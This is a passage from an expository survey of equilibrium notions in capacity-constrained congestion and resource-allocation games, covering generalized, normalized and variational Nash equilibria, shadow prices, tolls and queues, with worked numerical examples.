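which equals 60 minutes at x = 2½. In equilibrium 2½ units try the short cut and 1½ of them have to turn back. The average time is 60 minutes, as if the short cut did not exist. In a Bernstein–Smith equilibrium, one unit would take the short cut and three the main road, for an average of 52½ minutes.

Which of these answers is more realistic depends on what travellers know before they set out. Train passengers often find out only on the platform that a train is full, whereas a driver with a booked slot knows in advance that there is room. The strategic model is also harder to use. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the number of strategies grows exponentially and that the expected costs have no closed-form expression. Computing these costs requires a separate algorithm and an assumption about how travellers queue at each junction. The costs are not the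 gradient of any function, so there is no counterpart to Beckmann's Φ.

On trains it also matters who is already on board. Suppose a train with 100 places leaves its first stop with 60 passengers and picks up 40 more at the second. Under the definitions based on arc capacities, nobody else at the first stop can take this train, because it is full after the second. But it leaves the first stop with 40 free places, so an extra passenger could board there and keep somebody out at the second. Harks and colleagues therefore count a route as available if there is room at the moment of boarding, even if the switch would overfill the train later. The equilibrium condition becomes a quasi-variational inequality, in which the set of alternatives depends on the equilibrium itself.

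### A player too small to break the limit

In a game with finitely many players, a generalized Nash equilibrium is a state in which each player chooses the best option that keeps the loads in A, given what the others do. Jacquot and Wan conclude that this has no direct counterpart for a continuum of players, because a single nonatomic player, unlike a small group, has zero size, so a limit on the loads never restricts that player. Applying the definition literally would give an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium that happens to respect the limit, and often no such equilibrium exists.

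Su and colleagues give an example with no equilibrium. A single road has a cost equal to its load and a capacity of ½. There is one unit of potential travellers, who value the trip at amounts spread evenly between 2 and 3 and get nothing if they stay at home. If the load is ½ or less, somebody at home wants to set out. This holds even at exactly ½, because one more traveller does not change the load. If the load is above ½, the model gives everyone on the road an infinitely bad outcome, so they leave.

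If only groups of positive size may deviate, every state with a load of ½ is an equilibrium, because no group can enter without breaking the limit. Su and colleagues conclude that the earlier failure results from the definition of equilibrium and not from the capacity alone. But the small-group definition does not determine who travels. The total net benefit is 1.125 if the half who value the trip most are on the road, and 0.875 if the other half are.

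Considering small groups makes sense, even though each traveller in the model decides individually, because travellers in the same position have the same reason to move. A rule that lets one of them onto a full road therefore lets them all on.

### Minimum loads and ramp limits

A saturated route is one that nobody else can join, so saturation applies only to upper limits. In the earlier example with two time slots, the floor X_2 ≥ 4 held the loads at (6, 4), with prices of 6 and 10. Slot 1 is cheaper and has no cap, so by the definition of capacitated user equilibrium, consumers in slot 2 should switch. But no group can leave without taking slot 2 below its minimum. The ramp limit X_1 − X_2 ≤ 2 blocks the same move, because switching would widen the gap between the loads beyond 2.

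A definition that covers all these limits must be stated in terms of changes in the loads. Let Y = (Y_1, ..., Y_T) be a change in the loads that the players can make within their own sets S_i. It is a feasible direction if X + εY is in A for every sufficiently small ε > 0. Only limits that the loads X have already reached can make a direction infeasible.

| Limit reached | Condition on the change |
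|---|---|
| Cap, X_t = M_t | Y_t ≤ 0 |
| Floor, X_t = m_t | Y_t ≥ 0 |
| Largest permitted rise, X_{t+1} − X_t = b_t | Y_{t+1} ≤ Y_t |
| Largest permitted fall, X_{t+1} − X_t = a_t | Y_{t+1} ≥ Y_t |

In equilibrium, no feasible direction of change is profitable. If players care only about the price, this means that Σ_t c_t(X_t)Y_t ≥ 0 for every feasible direction Y. Jacquot and Wan state the condition with the tangent cone, the set of directions in which one can move from a point without leaving a given convex set.

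All the limits in the table are linear, so the set of permitted load vectors is convex. If two load vectors are permitted, so is everything between them, and one can start moving from either towards the other. Models that follow traffic through time can lack this property. In an example by Graf and Harks, cars arrive at a rate of 2 and can take either of two roads, each of which lets cars out at a rate of 1 and holds the rest in a queue. Both roads lead to a third, which has a limit on the number of cars it may hold at once. If all cars take the same road, they reach the third road at a rate of 1, and it stays within its limit. If they split evenly, they reach it at a rate of 2 and exceed the limit, as does any other split. Graf and Harks found that a variational inequality proposed in 2011 as the definition of equilibrium in such models can have no solution, and they return to small groups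 instead.

With ramp limits, it also matters whether only one group may move at a time. In the earlier example, consumers place 12 units in three slots with prices X_1 + 6, X_2 + 6 and X_3, and the load may rise by at most 1 from one slot to the next. At loads of (3.4, 3.8, 4.8), the prices are 9.4, 9.8 and 4.8. Consumers in slots 1 and 2 would prefer slot 3, but the load already rises by 1 from slot 2 to slot 3, so no group can move there on its own. The same limit prevents consumers in slot 2 from moving to slot 1 to save 0.4. This state therefore passes the small-group test, as do all the states on the line from (3⅔, 3⅔, 4⅔) to (3, 4, 5).

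If two equally large groups leave slot 1 together, one for slot 2 and the other for slot 3, the loads in slots 2 and 3 rise by the same amount, so the limit between them still holds. This move, Y = (−2, 1, 1), changes the total cost at current prices by −2·9.4 + 9.8 + 4.8 = −4.2. If several groups may move at once, only (3, 4, 5) remains an equilibrium. But the consumers who move to slot 2 lose 0.4 per unit, so they would agree only if someone compensated them, as the rebate for making room does.

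Jacquot and Wan use this joint test for nonatomic games and call the result a variational Wardrop equilibrium. The test considers the combined cost when any set of players changes choices, possibly in different ways, while the loads stay in A. In their 2018 version, they concede that such a state is not stable against individual changes, because a single consumer could move to the cheapest slot without affecting any load. They defend the definition by showing that, under suitable conditions, a variational Wardrop equilibrium is the limit of equilibria in games with more and more players, and that those equilibria are stable against individual changes.

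## Generalized, normalized and variational equilibrium with finitely many players

With finitely many players, stability against individual changes makes sense again, because each player affects the load. But this condition usually allows a range of equilibria, and the usual ways of choosing among them need some justification.

### From individual changes to joint ones

Let Q be the set of feasible profiles. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a profile x* in Q from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy while keeping the profile in Q. In 1954, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu studied games in which each player's options depend on the others' choices. Rosen (1965) returned to such games in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Calderón and Cotrina (2023), in *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen*, explain that Rosen's version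 is special because all players share one constraint set, as they do with an aggregate constraint.

Rosen's method compares a profile x with another feasible profile y through the sum

ρ(x, y) = Σ_i f_i(y_i, x_{−i}),

where x_{−i} stands for the choices of everyone except player i. Each term is what player i would pay after switching alone from x_i to y_i. Rosen looked for a profile x* at which no y in Q makes this sum lower than y = x* does. If y differs from x* for one player only, the condition says that this player cannot gain alone, so x* is a generalized Nash equilibrium. But y may also differ for several players at once, and then only the combined result has to be feasible. With smooth convex costs the condition is the variational inequality

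Σ_i ∇_i f_i(x*)·(x_i − x_i*) ≥ 0 for every x in Q,

where ∇_i f_i is the vector of player i's marginal costs. Its solutions are the variational equilibria, a term for which later papers usually cite the survey by Facchinei and Kanzow (2007).

Rosen also allowed a positive weight r_i in front of each player's term. A profile that solves the weighted inequality for some choice of weights is a normalized equilibrium. A player's weight does not affect which individual changes are profitable, so every normalized equilibrium is a generalized one. A normalized equilibrium with equal weights is variational. Paccagnan's thesis, *Distributed control and game design* (2019), presents the three sets of equilibria as nested. Some papers use "normalized" only for the case of equal weights.

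The condition for a generalized Nash equilibrium is a quasi-variational inequality, because the changes open to each player depend on the equilibrium itself. Patrick Harker proved in 1991 that under certain conditions a solution of a suitable variational inequality also solves the quasi-variational one, which is usually harder to solve. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *Revisiting Generalized Nash Games and Variational Inequalities*, found that applying Harker's theorem in the natural way makes its conditions impossible to satisfy in most settings, but that an indirect application covers every game with a shared constraint. Solving a variational inequality is thus a valid way to find one generalized equilibrium, though it won't find them all.

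Shadow prices give another view of the three notions. Suppose A consists of linear limits, numbered k = 1, 2, and so on. In a generalized Nash equilibrium each player i has a personal shadow price λ_k^i for limit k, roughly what this player would pay per unit for permission to exceed it alone. These prices can differ between players in any way. In a normalized equilibrium they satisfy

λ_k^i = λ_k / r_i for every limit k,

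so the ratio between two players' prices is the same for all limits. In a variational equilibrium every player has the same price for each limit, which is how *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) characterises it.

### Two firms and one short road

Two haulage firms each send 2 units of lorries between the same towns. A long road always takes 4 hours. A short road takes X hours when the firms together send X units over it, and its capacity is 2. If firm i sends x_i units by the short road, with x_i between 0 and 2, its total time differs from that of using only the long road by

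f_i = x_i(X − 4).

Without the capacity, each firm would send 4/3 units by the short road, for a load of 8/3. With it, the load is 2 in equilibrium, and a little more traffic on the short road would save firm i

4 − X − x_i = 2 − x_i

hours per unit. This is never negative, so neither firm wants to send less, and neither can send more. Every split of the 2 units is therefore a generalized Nash equilibrium, including (2, 0), where firm 2 has no access to the short road at all.

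At the split (½, 1½), with the other firm's choice fixed, firm 1 can choose anything from 0 to ½ and firm 2 anything from 0 to 1½. In the plane, these options form a rectangle with the current split at its top right corner, so the individual test covers only moves in which firms send less. The jointly feasible set Q is a triangle. The move to (1, 1) runs along its slanted edge and leaves the rectangle immediately, so the individual test does not cover it.

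The variational inequality includes this move. At a variational equilibrium, the firms have the same shadow price, so 2 − x_1 = 2 − x_2, which gives the split (1, 1) and a shadow price of 1 hour per unit.

### Weights as a division of the burden

Firm 1's personal shadow price is 2 − x_1, which equals x_2 because x_1 + x_2 = 2. Similarly, firm 2's is x_1. The equilibrium is normalized when r_1 x_2 = r_2 x_1, that is, when the firms share the short road in proportion to their weights.

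| Weights r_1 : r_2 | Split | Personal shadow prices | Change from use without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | −1/3 and −1/3 |
| 2 : 1 | (4/3, 2/3) | 2/3 and 4/3 | 0 and −2/3 |
| 3 : 1 | (3/2, 1/2) | 1/2 and 3/2 | +1/6 and −5/6 |

Paccagnan and colleagues credit Rosen with showing that the weights determine how the burden of meeting the limit is divided among the players. A player with a larger weight has a lower personal shadow price and gives up less. With weights of 2 : 1, firm 1 uses the short road exactly as much as it would without a limit, and firm 2 makes the whole reduction. With weights of 3 : 1, firm 1 uses the road more than it would without a limit, because firm 2's lower use makes it faster.

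Only the ratio of the weights matters, since multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes nothing (*On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria*, 2022). The two extreme splits (2, 0) and (0, 2) are not normalized equilibria because the weights must be positive. At (2, 0), for example, the personal shadow prices are 0 and 2, and no positive weights produce that ratio. In this game, all the splits are generalized equilibria, all except the two extremes are normalized, and only the midpoint is variational.

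Some modellers choose unequal weights on purpose. In *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human–Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025), a human and a robot carry different degrees of responsibility for a constraint they share. But according to *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025), equal shadow prices have become the de facto standard, and many papers assume them without saying so.

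### Hours, half-hours and euros

Suppose firm 1 begins to keep its accounts in half-hours. Its cost function doubles, but nothing else about the firm or the road has changed. The generalized Nash equilibria stay the same, since doubling all of firm 1's costs does not affect which of its options is cheapest. The variational equilibrium moves. Its condition is now

2(2 − x_1) = 2 − x_2,

and the solution is (4/3, 2/3), with a shadow price of 4/3. If firm 1 used minutes, its share would be 120/61, or about 1.97 of the 2 units.

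The variational inequality adds up costs across players, so under an aggregate constraint its solutions depend on the scale of each player's costs. Changing the unit in which a player's costs are measured has the same effect as changing that player's weight. This is a serious objection to the variational notion, because ordinary Nash equilibrium does not require comparing one player's costs with another's.

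The players could all use the same unit. This works well when the costs are sums of money, as with electricity bills, because a shadow price is then an amount of money per kilowatt-hour and a common price has a clear meaning. *First-Order Algorithms for Nonlinear Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2022) justifies equal multipliers this way, since in economic models they are the prices of shared resources. But when more than one common unit is available, the equilibrium can depend on which one is chosen. Suppose an hour is worth 20 euros to firm 1 and 10 euros to firm 2. If both firms count in hours, the variational equilibrium is (1, 1). If both count in euros, it is (4/3, 2/3). Choosing between the two units means deciding whether a firm with more valuable time should get more of the road.

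Another reply is that equal weights are the neutral way to share a burden. Paccagnan and colleagues report the usual reasoning that each player contributes equally to the average load and should therefore bear an equal part of the constraint. However, equal weights are neutral only once the units are fixed, and they equalise a price per unit, which can be far from an equal sacrifice. In an example from *Distributed control and game design*, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and together they must reach a total of at least 1. Their marginal costs are x_1 − x_2 and x_1 + 2x_2. Without the minimum, both choose 0. With it, every division of the total in which player 1 provides at least half is a generalized Nash equilibrium. Player 2's marginal cost exceeds player 1's by 3x_2, so the two can be equal only if player 2 provides nothing. The variational equilibrium is (1, 0), with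 player 1 carrying the whole load.

The set of all normalized equilibria does not depend on the units of cost, because a change of weights can undo any change of scale. Someone who doubts that the players' costs are comparable could therefore accept every normalized equilibrium without narrowing the set further. For the two firms, this would exclude only the two extreme splits.

### Two households in the wrong slots

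With more than one limit, requiring a generalized equilibrium to be normalized can exclude much more. Suppose two households each need 1 unit of electricity, which they can divide between two time slots. Each slot has a capacity of 1, and the price is the same flat rate in both. Household 1 prefers slot 1, and each unit it uses in slot 2 causes it inconvenience worth one euro. Household 2 prefers slot 2 and suffers the same inconvenience for each unit it uses in slot 1. Each household currently uses only the slot that the other prefers.

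Neither household can move alone, because the other slot is full. The profile is therefore a generalized Nash equilibrium, although a swap would save each household a euro. Every feasible profile is a generalized Nash equilibrium here, because the total demand of 2 equals the total capacity and both slots are always full.

To see whether the present state is normalized, let λ_1 and λ_2 be the common shadow prices of the two slots before division by the weights. Household 1 stays in slot 2 willingly only if slot 1 is sufficiently more expensive, and household 2 needs the opposite:

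λ_1 − λ_2 ≥ r_1 and λ_2 − λ_1 ≥ r_2.

Adding these gives 0 ≥ r_1 + r_2, which is impossible for positive weights. The households' personal shadow prices can be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a different slot is scarce for each household. Weights can scale one household's prices relative to the other's, but they cannot change which slot has the higher price for a household. The only normalized equilibrium is the profile after the swap, with each household in its preferred slot, and it is also variational. Changing one household's unit from euros to cents makes no difference here.

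### The case for the variational notion

Jacquot and Wan use variational equilibrium throughout their work on aggregate constraints. Their argument for it in the 2018 paper has five steps:

1. Without an aggregate constraint, a Nash equilibrium is stable against joint changes as well as individual ones.
2. With such a constraint, a generalized Nash equilibrium is stable only against joint changes that consist of individually feasible ones.
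3. Other joint changes may lower the total cost or even every player's cost, so the equilibrium can break down if players can make them.
4. A variational equilibrium withstands every feasible joint change, and individual changes too.
5. After a small change in the limits, a generalized equilibrium that is not variational may no longer be an equilibrium.

The rectangle and the triangle in the road example illustrate step 2, which is a matter of geometry. Steps 1 and 4 are true only in a limited sense. The variational inequality adds up what each player would gain if the others kept their choices fixed, and this can differ from what the players gain by changing their choices together. Suppose the short road's capacity is 2½. The variational equilibrium is then (1¼, 1¼), and each firm saves 1.875 hours compared with using only the long road. If both cut back to 1 unit, each would save 2 hours.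 Both firms could also gain from a joint change if there were no capacity limit, because Nash equilibrium does not rule out profitable agreements.

Step 3 fits the households exactly, but not the firms. In the variational inequality, the move from (½, 1½) to (1, 1) appears as a gain of ¾ of an hour for firm 1 and a loss of ¼ for firm 2, a net gain of half an hour. But the load stays at 2 throughout, and every unit on the short road saves either firm 2 hours. Firm 1 therefore gains one hour and firm 2 loses one, which leaves no surplus from which firm 1 could compensate firm 2. The apparent net gain comes from the own-load term, which includes the delay that firm 1's extra lorries would cause its others if firm 2 had not removed the same number. This term is negligible for players who hardly affect the load, so the argument is better suited to thousands of households than to two firms.

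Step 5 also gives different results in the two examples. In the household example, if each slot has a capacity of 1.01, household 1 can move 0.01 units into slot 1, which leaves 0.02 units of room in slot 2. Household 2 can then move 0.02 units there, making room in slot 1. After about a hundred such moves, both households are in the slots they prefer, and this is the only generalized Nash equilibrium left. In the road example, if the short road's capacity rises to 2.01, neither (½, 1½) nor (1, 1) is still an equilibrium, but each has a new generalized equilibrium within 0.01 of it. Slightly increasing the capacity therefore gives no reason to prefer the equal split.

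Jacquot and Wan add that variational equilibrium is a refinement of generalized equilibrium. In *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium*, Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012) use "refinement" to mean that whenever a game has a generalized equilibrium, it also has a variational one. They give sufficient conditions for this, which are also necessary for certain games. The result is useful to a modeller who wants to consider only variational equilibria without being left with none, but it doesn't show that players would reach one.

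### Who makes the joint change

Players in a noncooperative game cannot make binding agreements, which raises the question of who would carry out a joint change. Calderón and Cotrina rewrite Rosen's problem as an ordinary game between two fictitious players. One chooses a whole profile y to minimise ρ(x, y), and the other chooses x to match y as closely as possible. The first player then decides on the joint change alone, but this player does not exist in the original game.

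With a little spare capacity, the households can swap by moving one at a time. Without it, they have to move at the same time, which a booking system could arrange without paying or forcing anyone. Firm 2, however, has no reason to give up half a unit of road space. It would do so only if ordered or paid to, and either would change the game.

Someone usually has to enforce the limit. Flam and Ruszczynski (2008), in *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games*, note that coupling constraints require repeated coordination on the way to equilibrium. In a 2009 conference paper, Kulkarni and Shanbhag doubt whether generalized Nash equilibrium suits limits imposed from outside. They propose a "constrained Nash equilibrium", a strategy profile that satisfies the limit and is an equilibrium of the game without it. The two firms have no such equilibrium when the short road's capacity is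 2, because without the limit they would put 8/3 units on that road.

The appropriate equilibrium notion therefore depends on how the limit is enforced. If an operator charges every user the same unit price, set so that the load just meets the limit, the firms choose (1, 1), provided they trade off money and time in the same way. If the operator turns late arrivals away, a firm that has taken 1½ units can keep them, and the split depends on who came first. Generalized Nash equilibrium describes that situation better, and its many solutions reflect the possible orders of arrival.

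## Reading the limits as prices

In the example of the two haulage firms, a single price per unit of road space led to the variational equilibrium. The same is true for any number of players under linear limits, which have the form GX ≤ b, with one row of G per limit. The row for a cap on slot t has a 1 in column t, and the row for a floor has a −1 there. The row for a limit on the rise from slot t to slot t + 1 has a −1 in column t and a 1 in column t + 1.

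Paccagnan and colleagues show that, with convex costs, a profile x* with loads X* is a variational equilibrium exactly when there are shadow prices λ ≥ 0, one for each limit, that meet two conditions:

- λ_k = 0 for every slack limit k, that is, every limit that X* has not reached.
- x* is an ordinary equilibrium of the game without aggregate constraints in which each player i also pays (Gᵀλ)·x_i.

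The vector Gᵀλ lists the charge for a unit of each resource. Let κ_t and φ_t be the shadow prices of the cap and the floor in slot t, and μ_t that of the limit on the rise from slot t to slot t + 1. The charge in slot t is then

κ_t − φ_t + μ_{t−1} − μ_t.

A limit on how fast the load may fall adds two similar terms with the opposite signs. In the earlier example with three slots, μ_1 = 1 and μ_2 = 3, so the charges were −1, −2 and 3.

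### Deriving the prices

Suppose first that x* is an equilibrium of the priced game. Adding up the players' conditions gives

F(x*)·(x − x*) + λ·G(X − X*) ≥ 0

for every profile x in S_1 × ... × S_I. If x also respects the limits, then λ·GX ≤ λ·b. Slack limits have a price of zero, so λ·GX* = λ·b. The second term is therefore zero or negative, which means that the first must be zero or positive. That is the variational inequality.

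For the other direction, suppose that x* solves the variational inequality. Then x* minimises F(x*)·x over all jointly feasible profiles, with the marginal costs fixed at their equilibrium values. Lagrange's method replaces the limits by prices: for some λ ≥ 0, x* also minimises

F(x*)·x + λ·(GX − b)

over S_1 × ... × S_I, where the limits no longer apply. Since X is the sum of the x_i, this expression splits into a separate term for each player and a constant. Each x_i* therefore minimises (∇_i f_i(x*) + Gᵀλ)·x_i over S_i. With convex costs, this means that player i has no better choice in the priced game.

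The Lagrange step needs a mild condition. If the sets S_i have only flat sides, as with fixed demands and maximum charging rates, it is enough for some profile to respect the limits. For curved sets, Paccagnan and colleagues assume Slater's condition, which requires a profile that satisfies the curved constraints strictly. Without it, the necessary price can be infinite. Suppose a player can choose any point in a disc of radius 1, and the limit allows only one point, on the disc's edge. Moving a small distance θ along the edge breaks the limit by about θ²/2. If the player gains θ from the move, no finite price will prevent a small enough move.

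### Prices for a continuum of players

For road traffic, Correa and colleagues use the name BMW equilibrium, after Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten, for a flow that minimises Beckmann's function Φ subject to the capacities. A feasible flow with loads X* is a BMW equilibrium exactly when

Σ_a c_a(X_a*)(X_a − X_a*) ≥ 0 for every feasible X.

If a small group could gain by switching routes, the switch would violate this inequality. Every BMW equilibrium is therefore also a Bernstein–Smith equilibrium. The earlier example, in which v left-hand and w right-hand travellers share an arc of capacity 2, shows that the converse is false.

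At v = 1½ and w = ½, the right-hand travellers on the separate road would save half an hour on the arc, so a toll would have to be worth at least half an hour to keep them away. But the left-hand travellers gain nothing from the arc and would leave it at any positive toll. No toll therefore supports this state, although no small group can improve on it. The BMW equilibria are the states with w = 1 and v between 0 and 1, and their toll is zero. They include v = w = 1, where the arc is full but nobody outside would gain by using it.

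The variational Wardrop equilibrium of Jacquot and Wan extends the idea to households that divide their consumption over many hours and differ from one another in any number of ways. Each player θ, a point between 0 and 1, has a set of choices S_θ and a cost f_θ(x_θ, X) that is convex in x_θ. A profile x* with loads in A is a variational Wardrop equilibrium if

∫ g_θ·(x_θ − x_θ*) dθ ≥ 0 for every profile x with loads in A,

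where g_θ is player θ's marginal cost at x_θ* when the loads stay at X*. The cost may have kinks, such as a tariff that jumps at a certain level of use, and g_θ is then one of the slopes at the kink. If players care only about the common unit costs, the integral reduces to Σ_t c_t(X_t*)(X_t − X_t*), as in the BMW condition.

If the limits are linear, the derivation of the prices carries over, with an integral replacing the sum over players. One price for each limit is therefore enough, even for a continuum of different households. At these prices, almost every household's x_θ* is its best choice in S_θ. Once the operator collects the charges, a single consumer no longer gains by moving to the cheapest slot, which removes the defect that Jacquot and Wan concede.

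### Tolls, network charges and queues

The equivalence determines how large the charge must be, but not whether anyone receives it. In the earlier two-road example, two units of traffic share a one-hour road with capacity 1 and a two-hour road without a limit. One unit takes each road, and the shadow price of the capacity limit is one hour.

| What keeps other drivers off road 1 | Time on road 1, in hours | Charge on road 1 | Total travel time, in hours |
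|---|---|---|---|
| A toll | 1 | Money worth one hour | 3 |
| A queue | 2 | None | 4 |
| Permits given out by lot | 1 | None | 3 |

With either a toll or a queue, each driver's cost is two hours, for a total of four. The toll raises revenue worth one of those hours, which the authority can spend or return to the drivers, whereas the queue wastes that hour. In general, the two differ by λ·M, the sum of each road's shadow price times its capacity. Permits save the same hour as a toll, but the benefit goes to the drivers who win the lottery.

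A queue can bring the wait to the shadow price without anybody calculating it. Suppose two units of traffic arrive every hour and road 1 lets only one through. At first there is no wait, so everyone takes road 1, and the queue grows by one unit an hour. After an hour, a new arrival waits an hour, and both roads take two hours. From then on, each hour one unit joins the queue, one leaves it, and one takes road 2. The flow is (1, 1), and the wait stays equal to the shadow price for as long as the traffic keeps arriving.

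In this example, a toll worth one hour of drivers' time doesn't guarantee that the limit holds. It makes all drivers indifferent between the roads, so (1, 1) is an equilibrium of the priced game, but so is (2, 0), which puts twice the permitted traffic on road 1. The equivalence guarantees that the desired flow is an equilibrium at the right prices, but not that it is the only one. This problem often disappears when delays rise with traffic. In Pigou's example with a capacity of ½ and a toll of ½ on road 1, the delay plus toll on road 1 exceeds the delay on road 2 once more than half a unit of traffic uses road 1.

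On an electricity grid, the operator would add the price to the bill as a network charge, on top of the price of energy, in the hours when the limit applies. Waiting cannot replace the subsidy for a minimum load or the rebate under a ramp limit, because a wait cannot be negative. Su and colleagues allow such negative prices under general convex constraints. They also give an example of why users may not reach a minimum load on their own. If nobody uses the resource, a single newcomer is too small to bring the load up to the minimum, so everyone stays away.

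### Steep delays in place of limits

Instead of imposing a limit, a modeller can add a barrier term ε/(M_a − X_a) to the delay on each road. Correa and colleagues prove that if ε shrinks to zero, every limit point of the resulting equilibria is a BMW equilibrium. For a given ε, the equilibrium minimises

Φ(X) − ε Σ_a ln(M_a − X_a).

The logarithmic term rises to infinity at capacity and so keeps each load below its limit. As ε shrinks, the term has less effect away from the limit, and the minimisers approach those of Φ subject to the capacities. In the example of the shared arc, the left-hand travellers gain nothing from using the arc, so even a tiny extra delay makes them leave it. The flow approaches v = 0 and w = 1.

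Total travel times do not converge in the same way. In the two-road example, the equilibrium total stays at 4 hours for every ε, as shown earlier. But a planner who faces the same delays can make the total much lower by moving a few drivers to road 2. The best loads are (1 − √ε, 1 + √ε), with a total of 3 + 2√ε − ε hours. For ε = 0.0001, the planner puts 0.99 units on road 1, which reduces the extra delay there from an hour to 0.01 hours and the total to about 3.02 hours.

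As ε falls to zero, the ratio of the equilibrium total to the planner's total tends to 4/3. Under the hard capacity the ratio is 1, because the BMW equilibrium and the planner's flow are both (1, 1), with a total of 3 hours. The barrier model always counts the shadow price as travel time. A ratio of 4/3 describes the waste fairly if drivers really queue, because holding back a small fraction of them would nearly eliminate the queue. It greatly overstates the inefficiency if they pay a toll instead.

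### Without a toll, a queue or a controller

If road 1 has no toll, no queue and nobody at the entrance, the flow (1, 1) is hard to defend because it is not stable against individual changes. Su and colleagues prove that every flow within the capacities that is stable against such changes is a BMW equilibrium, but that some BMW equilibria are not stable in this sense. If only small groups can switch, the flow (1, 1) is stable, but so are many states on the shared arc that have no supporting toll. Correa and colleagues single out the BMW equilibrium because it is mathematically tractable.

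Jacquot and Wan reply mainly that their equilibrium is a limit of equilibria with finitely many players. This reply is incomplete because their theorem concerns variational equilibria of those finite games. The haulage firms had many other equilibria in which no firm could gain by changing its choice alone, so the theorem doesn't explain why players would reach the variational ones. Jacquot and Wan also note that researchers have long studied equilibria of this form in congestion games, but that is little evidence of how drivers behave.

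The barrier result is a better reply because it needs no coordinator. Drivers who respond to a delay that rises very steeply end up close to a BMW equilibrium by themselves. But the price then takes the form of lost time, so the result applies only where something like a queue exists.

The most convincing defence is that limits need enforcement anyway. Paccagnan and colleagues assume a central operator who measures the average load and announces the prices, while the players keep their cost functions private. (The algorithms discussed later address how the operator finds the right prices.) This describes an electricity grid reasonably well, since a company already bills every customer. It fits less well where the outcome depends on who comes first. For example, if left-hand travellers reach the shared arc first, they can take 1½ of its 2 units, and then even the loads differ from those of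 every BMW equilibrium.

### Prices that enforce a chosen load

An authority can also begin with the load it wants and look for prices that produce it. Harks (2019), in *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification*, calls a load vector u enforceable if there are prices λ ≥ 0 and a profile with loads exactly u in which every player makes a best choice given the prices and the costs at u. The search for such prices treats u as capacities and minimises the players' total cost, with costs fixed at their values at u. The shadow prices of these capacities are the natural candidates.

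Harks proves that the prices work if and only if the solution uses every capacity in full and the problem has no duality gap. A duality gap is the difference between the lowest cost under the limits and the best lower bound on that cost obtained by replacing the limits with prices.

In nonatomic traffic, every minimal load vector is enforceable. Roughly, a load vector is minimal if no flow can meet the demand while using less of some road and no more of any other. If some cars drive in circles, the load vector is not minimal, and nonnegative tolls could not produce it. The flow with the lowest total travel time is minimal if travel takes time on every road, so tolls can produce it. Harks credits three groups of researchers with earlier versions of this result, which allowed drivers to value time differently. Harks extends it to drivers whose travel costs differ in arbitrary ways from road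 to road.

Differences between drivers can make a toll more effective. In the two-road example, suppose one unit of drivers values an hour at 20 euros and the other unit at 10 euros. Any toll between 10 and 20 euros sends the first group to road 1 and the second to road 2. With a toll of 15 euros, the first group's cost is 35 euros on road 1 and 40 on road 2, while the second group's is 25 on road 1 and 20 on road 2. The flow (1, 1) is now the only equilibrium, whereas with identical drivers it was one of many. The authority can choose any toll in this range, depending on how much revenue it wants.

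When choices are indivisible, suitable prices may not exist. Suppose an appliance can run at 2 kilowatts, at 1 kilowatt or not at all, and its owner values the resulting discomfort at 0, 10 and 11 cents respectively. The operator wants a load of 1 kilowatt. The owner prefers half power to full power only if the price is at least 10 cents per kilowatt, and to switching off only if it is at most 1 cent per kilowatt, so no price makes half power the owner's best choice. Under the limit, the lowest cost is 10 cents, but the best bound from prices is 5½ cents, so the duality gap is 4½ cents.

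The gap disappears with two such households and a target of 2 kilowatts. At 5½ cents per kilowatt, each household is indifferent between running at full power and switching off, and the operator meets the target if one runs at full power and the other switches off. Indivisible choices are therefore less of an obstacle in large populations, though the price alone does not determine which household switches off.

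So far, players have taken the loads as given. Harks shows that for unsplittable players, such as those in Rosenthal's games, the same prices still work when players consider their own effect on the loads. A player who moves to a new road slows it down, which makes the move even less attractive. The argument requires that a player who uses a given road always puts the same amount of traffic on it. A haulage firm that can send either three or five lorries does not meet this condition. However, Harks cites separate proofs that tolls can also produce the optimal flow when players split their traffic.

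Harks applies the same approach to Frank Kelly and co-workers' model of internet traffic, in which each user chooses how much data to send and gains less from each additional unit. The right prices on the links keep the data flows within capacity.

### Users who value destinations differently

The shadow price of a capacity keeps the load within the limit, but it does not make users take account of the delay they cause others. Su and colleagues combine the two kinds of price in a model in which users also choose where to go. A user who values destination j at v_j receives v_j minus the cost of the route. If the total delay on each resource, X_e c_e(X_e), is a convex function of its load, an authority can achieve the highest total net benefit by charging

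X_e c_e′(X_e) + δ_e

on each resource e. The first term is a marginal-cost toll, equal to the delay that one more user imposes on everyone else. The second is a capacity price, which is zero unless the resource is full.

In one of their examples, nine units of travellers choose between two destinations, and their values for the two are spread evenly over all pairs of numbers between 0 and 3. The travel costs are 6X_1 + 33 and 4X_2. Without tolls, half a unit goes to destination 1 at a cost of 36, and 8½ units go to destination 2 at a cost of 34, so people choose destination 1 only if they value it at least 2 more than destination 2. The best loads are (2, 7), which need marginal-cost tolls of 12 and 28. With these tolls, people choose destination 1 if they value it at least 1 more than destination 2.

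Now suppose destination 2 can admit only 4½ units. Half of the travellers will go to each place only if the two trips cost the same, because everyone then goes to the destination they value more. At loads of (4½, 4½), travel costs and marginal-cost tolls add up to 87 for destination 1 and 36 for destination 2, so the capacity price at destination 2 is the difference, 51. Su and colleagues have in mind services such as air taxis, where this price would be a landing fee.

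Prices also resolve the earlier example that had no equilibrium, in which travellers value a trip at between 2 and 3 and the only road has a cost equal to its load and a capacity of ½. The best outcome is for everyone who values the trip at more than 2½ to travel. The marginal-cost toll is then ½ and the capacity price is 1½. Adding the travel cost of ½ gives a total of 2½, which is what the trip is worth to the last traveller. At these prices the people who value the trip most are the ones who travel, whereas the small-group definition did not determine who travels.

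A capacity price alone does not always maximise the total benefit. If the values lie between 0 and 1 and the capacity is 1, the road never fills and the capacity price is zero. Half of the travellers then set out, although the total benefit is highest if only a third do. A marginal-cost toll equal to the load reduces the share to a third.

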